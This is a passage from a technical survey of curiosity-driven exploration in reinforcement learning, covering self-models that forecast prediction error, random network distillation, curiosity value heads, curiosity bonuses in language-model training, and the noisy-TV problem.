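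The third method did best on every measure, but it combined error prediction, the creep towards 1 and the switching rule, so the comparison does not show how much each of them helped. Thrun and Möller also saw a limitation that would matter later. Their robot tends to explore everything, which is hopeless in a large world unless exploration is limited by some notion of relevance.

### A world model and a self-model that learn from images

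In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) built a version with deep networks. Their agent, which has no outside goal, is a sphere in a simulated 10-by-10-metre room with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. It sees through a forward-facing camera and can move and turn. When an object is in view and within 2 metres, which they call a play state, the agent can also push or twist it. With one object in the room, an action consists of eight numbers, two for the agent's own movement and six for the forces and torques it applies.

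Predicting the pixels of future images is hard, so the main version of the world model solves an easier problem called inverse dynamics. It receives the images from before and after a missing action, along with the neighbouring actions, and predicts the missing action. For each of the action's eight numbers, it chooses between "below −0.1", "above 0.1" and "in between", and its loss is the average cross-entropy over these choices. A second version predicts the next image in the compressed form that the inverse-dynamics network has learned.

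The self-model receives the two latest images and a proposed action. For each of the next T time steps, it outputs a probability distribution over ranges, or "bins", of world-model loss. As the agent acts, the program records which bin the world model's loss falls into and trains the self-model to predict that bin. Losses after the first step also depend on actions the agent has not yet chosen, so the self-model has to learn an average over what the agent usually does next.

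This self-model is a separate network with twelve convolutional layers. Its only inputs are images and actions, whereas the auxiliary heads on classifiers take the main network's activations as input. *Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), a companion paper by the same group, calls it the "loss model".

### Choosing between two actions

To score an action, the program turns each predicted distribution into an expected loss and adds up the results over the T steps:

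$$\sigma(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{c} c\;p_i(c \mid a)$$

where c is the loss that a bin stands for. The agent samples 1,000 random actions, scores them all, and draws one of them from a Boltzmann distribution:

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{\beta\,\sigma(a)}$$

The constant β sets how strongly the agent favours high scores.

Suppose there are just two candidate actions, two future steps and three bins, which stand for losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. The self-model might output these probabilities:

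| Action | Step | Loss 0.1 | Loss 0.4 | Loss 0.8 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.16 |
| Turn away | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Push the cone | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Push the cone | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Turning away scores 0.42 and pushing scores 1.11. The probability of pushing is therefore

$$\frac{e^{1.11\beta}}{e^{1.11\beta}+e^{0.42\beta}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.69\beta}}$$

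which is 0.67 for β = 1 and 0.97 for β = 5. With β = 0 the agent would ignore the self-model and choose at random.

This rule corrects overestimates of the world model's loss better than underestimates. If the self-model predicts too high a loss for pushing the cone, the agent pushes it, and the self-model learns from the lower loss that results. If the prediction is too low, the agent seldom pushes the cone and collects little evidence of the mistake. Random sampling still makes the agent try neglected actions occasionally, and Thrun and Möller's creep towards 1 dealt with the same problem more directly.

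### From self-motion to play

At first the agents seemed to act at random. The world model's loss fell as the model learned how the agent's movements change the view. For agents with a self-model, the loss then rose again because they had begun to approach and push objects, which is harder to predict. In the main version, the share of frames with object interaction rose to about 60 per cent.

Haber and colleagues compared this agent with three controls. In the first, the world model trained as usual but the agent acted at random. In the second, the self-model chose the actions, but the part of the world model that encodes images kept its random starting weights. The third combined both changes.

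| World model's encoder | Actions chosen by | Frames with object interaction | Accuracy on forces applied to objects | Localisation error (pixels) | Recognition accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Self-model | 61.1% | 51.1% | 4.36 | 28.5% |
| Learned | Chance | 0.40% | 42.1% | 5.94 | 12.3% |
| Frozen | Self-model | 47.9% | 33.1% | 10.14 | 22.0% |
| Frozen | Chance | 0.50% | 20.8% | 15.04 | 13.0% |

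The agent whose world model predicted compressed images interacted with objects in only 12.8 per cent of frames. When the size of the room and the agent's top speed were halved, the same stages occurred in the same order, but about four times as fast.

With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the main agent went through a further stage in which it gathered both objects and interacted with them together, and the world model's loss rose again. This did not happen with a horizon of 5 steps, or with the compressed-image version at any horizon. One possible explanation is that bringing two objects together takes many steps, so only a long forecast makes the effort worthwhile. But σ is a sum over steps, so a longer horizon can also make the agent less random. If two actions differ by 0.1 in expected loss at every step and β is 1, the agent picks the higher-loss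 action 62 per cent of the time with T = 5 and 98 per cent with T = 40. Unless β was rescaled for the longer horizon, this effect could explain part of the difference in play.

The last two columns of the table come from transfer tests, which measure whether the networks had learned anything useful for other visual tasks. Haber and colleagues fitted linear models to the activations in each layer, using 16,000 labelled images, and tested the best layer on 8,000 others. The recognition task was to name which of 16 shapes was in view, and guessing would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Training with two objects in the room raised the main agent's score to 39.7 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for random actions. Both policies had the same 0.92 per cent error in detecting whether an object was present at all. The best layer could come from the world model or the self-model, so better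 transfer does not necessarily mean a better world model.

### What the controls isolate

The random-policy control isolates the effect of choosing actions, because it used the same world model and the same room. The policy driven by the self-model produced about 150 times as many object interactions as the random policy, and the world model then predicted forces on objects better. It was almost as accurate on the agent's own movement (95.3 per cent for forward motion, against 96.0 with the random policy), although it had trained on far less of it.

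That comparison doesn't show that the agent needed to forecast its own errors. An agent that approached objects for some other reason, such as a reward for being near them, would have collected similar data. An agent rewarded for the world model's loss after the fact, with no explicit forecast, might have done so too. Haber and colleagues tested neither. One NIPS reviewer of the paper (2018) asked whether the agents were good compared with other approaches or "just better than the ablated alternatives", but found the reply on this point somewhat reassuring. Another could not tell what the accuracy figures had been computed on, and wondered how well the method would work with more than two objects.

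The frozen-encoder control is more informative because the agent still interacted with objects in nearly half of all frames, even though its world model was much worse. Objects are harder to predict than self-motion for almost any world model in this room, so an agent can find them without a self-model finely tuned to one particular world model. The control doesn't test this cleanly, because the upper layers of the world model still learned.

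The choice of bins adds to the doubt. With one object in the room, the main agent's self-model only had to predict whether the loss would exceed a single threshold, 0.28. According to the paper's supplement, this number was "tuned for object attention". Once the world model had been trained for a while, the threshold had to lie below almost all losses during play and above almost all losses from self-motion. From then on, predicting whether the loss would be high was nearly the same as predicting whether an object would be in play, so a network that had learned only to recognise when an object was within reach would have scored well. The two-object experiments used three thresholds, which required a finer forecast.

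Still, the self-model must have followed the world model to some extent. The agent had no preference for objects early on. It developed one after the world model had learned self-motion, although the room and images had not changed. By then, the losses from self-motion had probably dropped below the threshold, and the self-model had learned to predict these lower losses. A stronger test would be to give an agent a self-model trained on the losses of a different world model at a different stage of learning. If the agent explored less well, this would show that exploration depends partly on accurate information about the agent's own world model.

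Haber's agent can run into its own version of the noisy TV, because no model could work out the exact force with which the agent pressed an object into the floor. *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity* (Kim, Sano and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, replaced high loss with learning progress for this reason.

### Confidence measures as inputs

Haber's agent uses its error forecasts only to choose what to explore. *Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) had already proposed a broader role for such forecasts. An agent would learn several measures of confidence in each of its predictions and include them in its description of the current state. Its policy could then learn what to do when confidence is low, perhaps exploring in a safe place and slowing down or stopping in a dangerous one.

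Their building block is the general value function, which predicts the future total of any signal C that the agent can measure, such as battery level, instead of reward:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[C_{t+1} + \gamma\,C_{t+2} + \gamma^2 C_{t+3} + \dots \,\big|\, S_t = s\big]$$

The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the prediction reaches. (In the full definition it can vary from state to state.) The agent learns v from the temporal-difference error, the gap between its prediction and a slightly better-informed one made a step later:

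$$\delta_t = C_{t+1} + \gamma\,v(S_{t+1}) - v(S_t)$$

Sherstan and colleagues suggest using signals from inside the learning process as C. If C is a constant, the prediction measures how often the agent has visited a state. It starts at zero and moves closer to its target with every visit. If the target is 1 and each visit closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the prediction reaches 0.65 after ten visits. If C is the temporal-difference error of another prediction, the agent learns how wrong that prediction tends to be. Squaring the error first is safer, since errors of +10 and −10 would otherwise cancel out. Another option is to measure the variance of a signal, which the agent can compute as the difference between two general value functions.

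One example is a robot on a 3 × 3 grid that predicts the colour of the wall in each direction. The upper wall keeps changing colour. The robot tends to move up and left, so it gets plenty of practice at both the upward and leftward predictions in the upper-left corner. The error estimate for the leftward prediction is low, so the robot can trust that prediction. The estimate for the upward prediction remains high despite all the visits. Neither the error estimate nor the visit count is enough alone, because high error after few visits suggests ignorance, while high error after many visits suggests noise or a predictor too simple for its task.

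*Introspective Agents* is a short position paper. The grid illustrates what the measures would look like, but the paper does not test whether a robot that receives them as inputs makes better decisions.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

The closest descendant of Haber's self-model drives a rover. Levy, Bouton and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Where It Matters*, trained a world model in simulation and then had to correct it on soft, steep ground, where a planetary rover can afford few failed attempts. Their system, TERRA, keeps the binned loss predictor but makes three changes. It forecasts losses along whole sequences of ten planned actions, where Haber's self-model received only the first action. It reads the encoded history that also feeds the world model, so the two share a view of the situation. And it predicts a loss that gives extra weight to errors that matter for the task:

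$$L = c_1\,\lVert \hat o - o\rVert^2 + c_2\,\lVert \nabla_o R \odot (\hat o - o)\rVert^2$$

The second term multiplies each error by how sensitive the task reward R is to that part of the observation. Suppose the world model is off by 0.5 on both wheel slip and the height of distant ground. If the reward changes by 2 for each unit of slip and does not depend on the height of the distant ground, the weighted squared errors are 1 and 0. This weighting is a version of the relevance that Thrun and Möller had found missing. The planner adds the expected loss, multiplied by a constant, to the task reward it predicts for each sequence. As the world model improves, the bonus shrinks and the rover focuses on climbing.

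Levy and colleagues tested the system on a 20-degree slope of loose soil, using world models trained on data with either no slopes or only firm ground. In simulation, it reached about 90 per cent success within five attempts, averaged over 100 random seeds, and outperformed four other exploration methods. On a real 75-kilogram rover, it learned to climb a slope of imitation Martian soil in three to five attempts. The system's predecessors had explored only to improve their world models, so this is better evidence that predicting errors can help an agent complete a task.

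*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) trains the second network, called the critic, on a different target: the error that the world model still makes just after training on an example. The critic's prediction serves as an estimate of the error that will remain in the end. The agent's reward is the world model's current error minus this estimate. For example, a noisy situation with an error of 7.1 and an estimate of 7.0 gives a reward of 0.1, while a learnable one with an error of 5 and an estimate of 2 gives a reward of 3.

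They tested it on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in one half shows a fixed pattern, and each cell in the other half shows a new random pattern at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the world model's average error on the learnable half was 1.86 with the critic, 2.35 with random actions and 7.11 when the reward was the raw error. Within 400 steps, the critic's estimate of the noise in the random half was within 5 per cent of the true level, long before the world model had finished learning. At least on this grid, it seems easier to learn how hard something is to predict than to learn to predict it.

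Bhaskara and Wang also tested a reward equal to the drop in error after one training step, which they trace to Schmidhuber's 1991 paper. It finished at 2.94, worse than random actions. Schmidhuber's system differed slightly, measuring the change in a confidence network's forecast. Because that network averages over many visits, much as the critic does, the poor result for the one-step version is not evidence against the original.

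*Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) does not use a dedicated error predictor. It gives a simulated fish two world models, one that learned in a different environment and was then frozen, and one that keeps learning. The fish's reward depends on how much the two models' predictions differ, compared with how much they have differed recently. Because the frozen model is a fixed reference, the reward does not fade as the other model learns. Real zebrafish larvae stop swimming for a while when an experimenter makes their efforts useless, and the simulated fish also switched between effort and passivity in this way.

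In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested 24 internal rewards in the same agent, which was built on a world model called DreamerV3. They measured how well the resulting world models supported tasks that the agent had not trained for. Simple curiosity rewards often matched or beat more complicated ones. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, plain prediction error did very well, although the best method reached only 51 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the task itself. The exploring policy in these agents learns from imagined sequences of events, so prediction error here is the difference between a small predictor's output and what the world model imagines will happen next. The agent can compute this error before it acts. It plays much the same part as a self-model's forecast, but no network has been trained on the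 world model's past errors to produce it.

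## Curiosity rewards and the value estimates that forecast them

Most curious agents receive a prediction error as a reward after each step and learn from it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, without a network dedicated to predicting another network's errors. Such algorithms usually estimate the reward still to come. When the reward is prediction error, that estimate forecasts the agent's own future prediction errors, even if its designers did not intend it to.

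### Surprise as a reward

The intrinsic curiosity module of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, is a standard way of turning surprise into reward. An encoder φ turns each image s into a list of 288 numbers. An inverse model receives the lists for two successive images and learns to name the action that came between them. A forward model receives the first list and the action $a_t$, and predicts the second list. The curiosity reward is the forward model's squared error:

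$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here η is a scaling constant. If η is 1 and the prediction misses two of the numbers by 0.6 and 0.8 and gets the others right, the reward is ½ × (0.36 + 0.64) = 0.5.

The inverse model is used only to train the encoder. An agent that predicted raw pixels could earn curiosity rewards forever by watching leaves move in a breeze. The leaves don't help the inverse model identify the agent's action, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent them.

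Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room maze from the game Doom, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps away, it learned to reach the vest in every run, while the same learning algorithm without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, it succeeded in two of its three runs. The agent never succeeded when random numbers replaced the curiosity reward, so that reward didn't help merely by adding variety. In Super Mario Bros, an agent with no reward from the game learned to cross more than 30 per cent of the first level.

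### Matching a random network

A simpler signal comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. Two networks receive the same image. The target network f has random weights that never change. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the images the agent encounters, and learns to reproduce the target's output. Its error is the reward:

$$i_t = \big\lVert \hat f(s_{t+1}) - f(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

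The target's output is meaningless in itself, but the method works because the predictor becomes accurate on images like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate on others. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on many handwritten zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Its error on new images of the other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit. In principle the predictor could learn to copy the target on every possible image, and its error would then no longer indicate novelty, but ordinary training did not generalise that far.

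A prediction can fail because (1) the network has seen too little similar data, (2) the outcome is random, (3) the network is too limited or lacks information, or (4) training has not found the best fit. Random network distillation removes the second and third causes, since the target is a fixed function of the image and the predictor can represent that function. The remaining error mostly reflects how unfamiliar the image is. Unfamiliarity is only one kind of ignorance, though. An agent that has seen every screen of a game many times may still not know which key opens which door.

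The signal has practical weaknesses too. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) points out that the signal depends on a suitable choice of random weights and disappears as the predictor adapts. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) draws the target's outputs from a normal distribution instead, to make the bonus more consistent.

### How an agent comes to predict its own curiosity

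An agent that cared only about its next reward would never cross a familiar corridor to reach an unfamiliar room. Its value estimate therefore has to forecast the return, the discounted sum of all future rewards. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) gives the simplest learning rule, which moves the estimate by a fraction α of the temporal-difference error:

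$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\big[R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\big]$$

The rule works the same way whatever the source of the reward. If R is a curiosity reward, V learns to predict the discounted sum of future curiosity rewards. V is then one of the general value functions that Sherstan and colleagues proposed, with surprise as the signal.

Suppose an agent stands at the start of a corridor. Two steps take it to a door, and a third takes it into a new room, where it receives a curiosity reward of 1. It receives no further curiosity rewards after that. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the correct forecast is 1 at the door, 0.9 one step before it, and 0.9² = 0.81 at the start.

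This forecast differs from the self-model's forecast in Haber's agents, which predicted losses over a fixed number of steps after one proposed action. A value estimate is a single number with no fixed horizon, calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep behaving as it does now.

Some agents take the action with the highest estimated value. Others use the estimate during training to judge how well an action turned out. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that Burda and colleagues used, makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than forecast, and less likely if it led to less.

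### A separate value head for curiosity

Burda and colleagues gave their agent two value heads because they wanted to treat points and curiosity differently when a game ends. Points should stop counting at "game over". Otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose on purpose and repeat. Curiosity should carry on, because the agent can still find new things in the next game, and an agent whose curiosity return ended there might avoid risky moves that lead to new rooms. As returns add up, the two forecasts can too:

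$$V = V_E + V_I$$

$V_E$ forecasts the game's rewards, and $V_I$ forecasts the curiosity rewards. $V_I$ therefore predicts the predictor network's future errors, but on a relative scale, because the program divides the curiosity rewards by a running estimate of how much the curiosity returns vary.

The detailed tests used Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first level has 24 rooms and where rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent with no access to the score explored more rooms when curiosity rewards continued past "game over", and one such run found 21. When the agent also received the score, continuing the curiosity rewards still led it to explore more rooms, but it earned about the same number of points.

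The second head was useful because it allowed different rules for the two kinds of reward. When both rewards stopped at "game over", a single head that predicted their sum did slightly better than two. None of these tests removed the forecast of curiosity rewards, since the single head also learned it, mixed with the forecast of points.

A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99 and 90% with 0.999. Raising the discount factor for game rewards to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but doing the same for curiosity rewards reduced it. This is possibly because a distant curiosity reward can fade before the agent reaches it.

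In 2018, the average final scores were as follows.

| Game | Random network distillation | PPO without curiosity | Forward-model curiosity | Previous best | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 2,209 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 3,700 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 15,806 | 69,571 |
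| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,380 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,813 | 1,188 |

The result on Montezuma's Revenge stood out because no earlier method had beaten the average human at the game without demonstrations or access to its internal state. The forward-model agent differed only in what its predictor predicted, and it got stuck moving between two rooms, an example of the noisy television problem.

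The best agents often found 22 of the 24 rooms but rarely finished the level. The level has four keys and six doors, and the last room is behind two locked doors, so the agent has to save two keys and pass up the immediate reward for opening easier doors. Burda and colleagues concluded that curiosity gave the agent too little incentive to do this, and that their method handles short-term decisions but not long-term plans.

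### Forecasts that outlast the surprise

A curiosity reward shrinks as the agent gets used to a place, but the value estimate falls only as the agent relearns it. Suppose that the forecasts in the corridor are correct and that the new room then becomes familiar all at once, so that entering it yields nothing. With the simple learning rule above and α = 0.1, the forecasts change like this:

| Further trips | Forecast at the start | One step before the door | At the door |
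|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The correct value is zero everywhere from the first of these trips. The correction spreads backwards one step per trip, so the estimate at the start barely changes while the one at the door falls sharply. After ten trips, the estimate at the start still wrongly implies that something unfamiliar lies ahead, although the network that measures unfamiliarity detects nothing new in the room. Algorithms that learn from longer stretches of actual reward, as PPO usually does, correct the error sooner. If each update used the whole return, the estimate at the start would drop to 0.28 after ten trips.

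Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, explain why this problem is built into curiosity rewards. The standard proofs that value estimates converge apply only when the same situation keeps yielding the same reward on average. A curiosity reward also depends on visit counts or a predictor's weights, which change throughout training and which the agent cannot observe. The intrinsic curiosity module and random network distillation both have this property.

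According to *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (Morere and Ramos, 2020), agents whose value estimates include outdated bonuses tend to explore too much and may get stuck moving back and forth between neighbouring states. The reward can also vanish before the agent has learned to follow it. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they kept the predictor from learning any faster so that the agent had time to use the fading rewards as "stepping-stones" to other new places.

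A curiosity reward that falls too low can also cause problems. Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros, then let it keep learning from curiosity alone on the third. It kept getting stuck at the same difficult point, and as everything before that point became familiar, the reward fell to almost nothing. The average distance the agent covered dropped from 319 to 98, as further training on a near-zero reward gradually ruined a policy that had worked.

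One remedy, from Morere and Ramos, is to learn a separate exploration value U for each action, alongside the ordinary value Q, and choose actions by Q + κU. An outdated U can still mislead the agent, but setting κ to zero stops exploration at once, without any relearning. Another remedy, *Never Give Up* (2020), bases its bonus on how new a situation is within the current episode, so a place the agent has visited thousands of times can produce a bonus again in the next episode. A second factor, which measures novelty over the agent's whole life, scales this bonus, and that factor's influence fades over time.

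Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead give the agent the record from which the program computes its bonus, such as a table of how often it has visited each place. The reward is then a fixed function of what the agent observes. In the corridor, the agent could learn that a room with a count of zero gives a reward of 1 and a room with a count of fifty gives almost none, and its value estimate could fall as soon as the count rose. In their tests, this improved exploration with several kinds of bonus. Of all these remedies, it comes closest to giving an agent usable information about its own experience, although the information comes from an external tally.

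### Unfamiliar places and places that lead to them

A place yields a curiosity reward when it is unfamiliar, whereas the value estimate that forecasts this reward is high when the place leads somewhere unfamiliar. The start of the corridor is familiar and yields no curiosity reward, but its value is 0.81. An unexplored cupboard with no other exit yields a reward of 1 when the agent enters, but its value is zero once the agent is inside.

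*DORA The Explorer* (Choshen, Fox and Loewenstein, 2018) bases a method on this difference. A count of how often an agent has tried an action is local because it does not reflect what the action leads to. The paper's "E-values" generalise such counts by spreading exploratory value back along the agent's path, and agents that used them learned better than agents that used ordinary counts.

A value estimate learned this way still depends on past visits. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* points out that an agent can be rewarded for observing something only after observing it, when it is no longer new. The agent can forecast the reward for opening an unfamiliar door only from the door's resemblance to other doors. An agent may also use up the rewards near the edge of the known region without crossing it, a failure known as detachment. *Planning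 to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) avoids the dependence on past visits by using a world model to imagine future states and estimate their novelty in advance. This worked better than a version that detected novelty only after reaching a state.

In people, the place that arouses curiosity is often different from the one that satisfies it. For example, a detective story arouses curiosity that its last chapter satisfies. Ady, Günther and colleagues (2022), in *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, built this separation into an agent on an 11 × 11 grid. Whenever the agent reached the central square, the program picked a target square near the top, and a temporary value function led the agent there. The program then erased that function, while a second, permanent value function kept a trace of the episode. Over 30 trials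 of 5,000 steps, the central square gained the most value in the permanent function and the targets gained little, so the agent learned to return to the square that triggered the search rather than to past targets. But the designers chose in advance which square would arouse curiosity, so the agent did not detect any gap in its own knowledge.

An agent can forecast its curiosity rewards perfectly and still miss useful information. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At the start, the agent can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. Or it can play with the display, which shows digits and colours according to a rule the agent already knows. The researchers prove that with one standard count-based bonus, every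 policy that maximises the reward over 64 or more steps skips the inspection, because the display offers more variety. An agent with exact value estimates would skip it too, because those estimates correctly predict a reward that is a poor measure of what there is to learn.

### Curiosity bonuses in language-model training

Developers now train language models to reason by having them write out solutions, checking the final answers with a program and rewarding the correct ones. A model trained this way often settles too early on a few ways of solving problems. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novelty or curiosity among five strategies for making such models explore more.

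Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, began by counting. They converted each solution into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted the solutions in each cell. Most solutions landed in the same few neighbouring cells, so the counts could hardly distinguish new reasoning from old. They then turned to two signals from the model itself. The first measures how improbable the model found its own solution:

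$$B_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

Here q is the question, $o_t$ is the t-th of the solution's T tokens (words or parts of words), and π is the probability the model gave to that token. Dai and colleagues call this perplexity, although strictly it is the logarithm of perplexity. To keep the model from writing strange text just to collect the bonus, they cap it at a fraction of the reward r for the answer:

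$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B_{\text{actor}}\Big)$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, with ω = 1 and κ = 4, so the bonus is capped at 0.25. If αB, the bonus before capping, is 0.05 for a confident solution and 0.40 for an unusual one, the confident solution receives 1.05 if correct and −0.95 if wrong, while the unusual one receives 1.25 if correct and −0.75 if wrong. The total reward is therefore highest for unusual correct solutions and lowest for confident mistakes.

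The second signal requires a value network. Dai and colleagues attach several value heads to one language model and train each on a different random subset of the solutions. The fewer similar solutions the model has seen, the more the heads' estimates should differ. The curiosity bonus is the standard deviation of these estimates. If four heads estimate the chance of success at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is about 0.22. If all four estimates are 0.5, it is zero.

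They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They used PPO, which has a value network, and GRPO, which has none and compares each solution with others for the same question. These are the percentages of correct answers on four tests, averaged over 16 attempts per problem on all except MATH:

| Training | MATH | AMC23 | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
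| GRPO | 87.3 | 63.6 | 20.8 | 21.0 |
| GRPO with perplexity bonus | 87.7 | 67.8 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| PPO | 86.6 | 64.1 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| PPO with 4 value heads | 87.3 | 63.9 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| PPO with 16 value heads | 88.3 | 65.0 | 20.5 | 20.0 |

The gains are modest. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one extra problem per attempt. Results with value heads were also uneven, and the model did worse on MATH with two or eight heads than with plain PPO. With a constant perplexity bonus, the average over the four tests was 48.2, the same as with no bonus, but it rose to 50.6 when the bonus stayed strong early in training and then dropped abruptly.

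Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct solutions than in its wrong ones, but this gap later disappeared, which Dai and colleagues call "calibration collapse". With the perplexity bonus, the gap remained, so the model's confidence stayed informative. The spread among the value heads behaved roughly as a signal of ignorance should. It fell during training and was smaller on the training problems than on new mathematics problems or science questions from another test.

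Neither version learns to predict future curiosity bonuses. The value heads predict whether the answer will earn the task reward, and the curiosity bonus is the disagreement among their predictions. The program adds this bonus directly to the training signal for the current step but leaves it out of the heads' prediction targets. GRPO has no value estimate. Both bonuses can therefore mark a line of reasoning as unfamiliar, but neither can indicate that a familiar first step leads to unfamiliar reasoning.

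*ExTra* (2026) measures novelty by the distance between numerical representations of whole solutions, which needs no extra training. The failed counting experiment does not rule out this approach, since sorting solutions into cells discards small differences between them. *SuS* (2026) combines a bonus for surprising strategies with a second signal that would make behaviour repetitive if used alone. It reports better results on mathematical reasoning than existing methods.

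### One forecast for success and novelty

Robot policies built on language models use a value estimate again. In *Venture*, Yardımcı (2026) adds random network distillation to GR00T N1.7, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The predictor takes the output of the model's vision-language part and the robot's state as input. A single value head learns to predict the combined return from success and novelty. Yardımcı sets the weight of the bonus so that an average episode earns a tenth as much from novelty as from one success. But in a replay of stored episodes, changing the starting point of the running averages that scale the bonus made novelty worth 2.3 to 2.9 times as much as a success.

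After training on episodes of tasks that the robot could solve, the predictor gave an episode of an unsolved task a higher novelty score than an episode of a solvable one in 82 to 84 per cent of comparisons. But in a first pair of training runs, one with the bonus and one without, the bonus did not improve results on tasks where the robot had started with no successes. On ten tasks left out of these runs, which the robot could often solve beforehand, it succeeded in 75 of 100 attempts with the bonus and 66 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

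The design also uses the value head's estimate to measure the robot's competence, which helps set how much random variation goes into its movements. On a task the robot never solves, its only reward is for novelty, so any positive return the head correctly forecasts is future curiosity reward. The program nevertheless treats this forecast as a sign of competence. The average effect is small because the curiosity bonus is small, and a separate value head for curiosity, like the one in random network distillation, would eliminate the effect.

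## Telling ignorance from noise

An agent that seeks out prediction error can get stuck in front of a noisy television, however accurately it forecasts the error.

Suppose an agent watches three screens, each either light or dark, and predicts the next state of each. It has already learned the pattern on the first screen. On the second, the probability it gives to the right answer has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, so its squared error has dropped from 0.25 to 0.16. The third shows static, which is light or dark at random.

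| Screen | Error 100 visits ago | Error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned pattern | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Learnable pattern | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Static | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

An error-seeking agent prefers the static as soon as it begins to learn the second pattern. It would make the same choice with a perfect self-model, because 0.25 is the correct forecast of its error on static. An agent that seeks learning progress stays with the second screen.

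### Experiments with noisy televisions

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) separately tests two forms of the noisy television. In one, the television is already on somewhere in the world. In the other, the agent has a remote control and can turn the television on by pressing a button.

One of their tests uses the second form in MountainCar, a simple control task in which the agent observes a car's position and velocity. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra control. Setting it above zero freezes the car and replaces the true observation with random numbers. Hou and colleagues divided the possible positions and velocities into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited, averaging over five runs:

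| What the agent is rewarded for | Cells visited without noise | Cells visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in learned features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in matching a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The first row is the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues, whose encoder was designed to ignore anything that does not help identify the agent's action. That protects against noise the agent does not cause, such as leaves moving in a breeze, but probably not against noise it can trigger with a remote control. A sudden jump to random numbers reveals that the agent used the control, so representing the jump helps identify the action. Random network distillation, in the second row, has a target with no randomness, but fresh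 random observations stay unfamiliar for a long time.

Learning progress lost the least performance when noise was added, although it explored less than disagreement without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because its results varied widely between the five runs (a standard deviation of 14.6 points).

Hou and colleagues also built a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. The learning-progress agent visited 1,434 and 1,340 places in these two versions, the most of any method. In the maze without noise, a method that rewards situations very different from those the agent has already met in the same episode did best, visiting 1,276 places.

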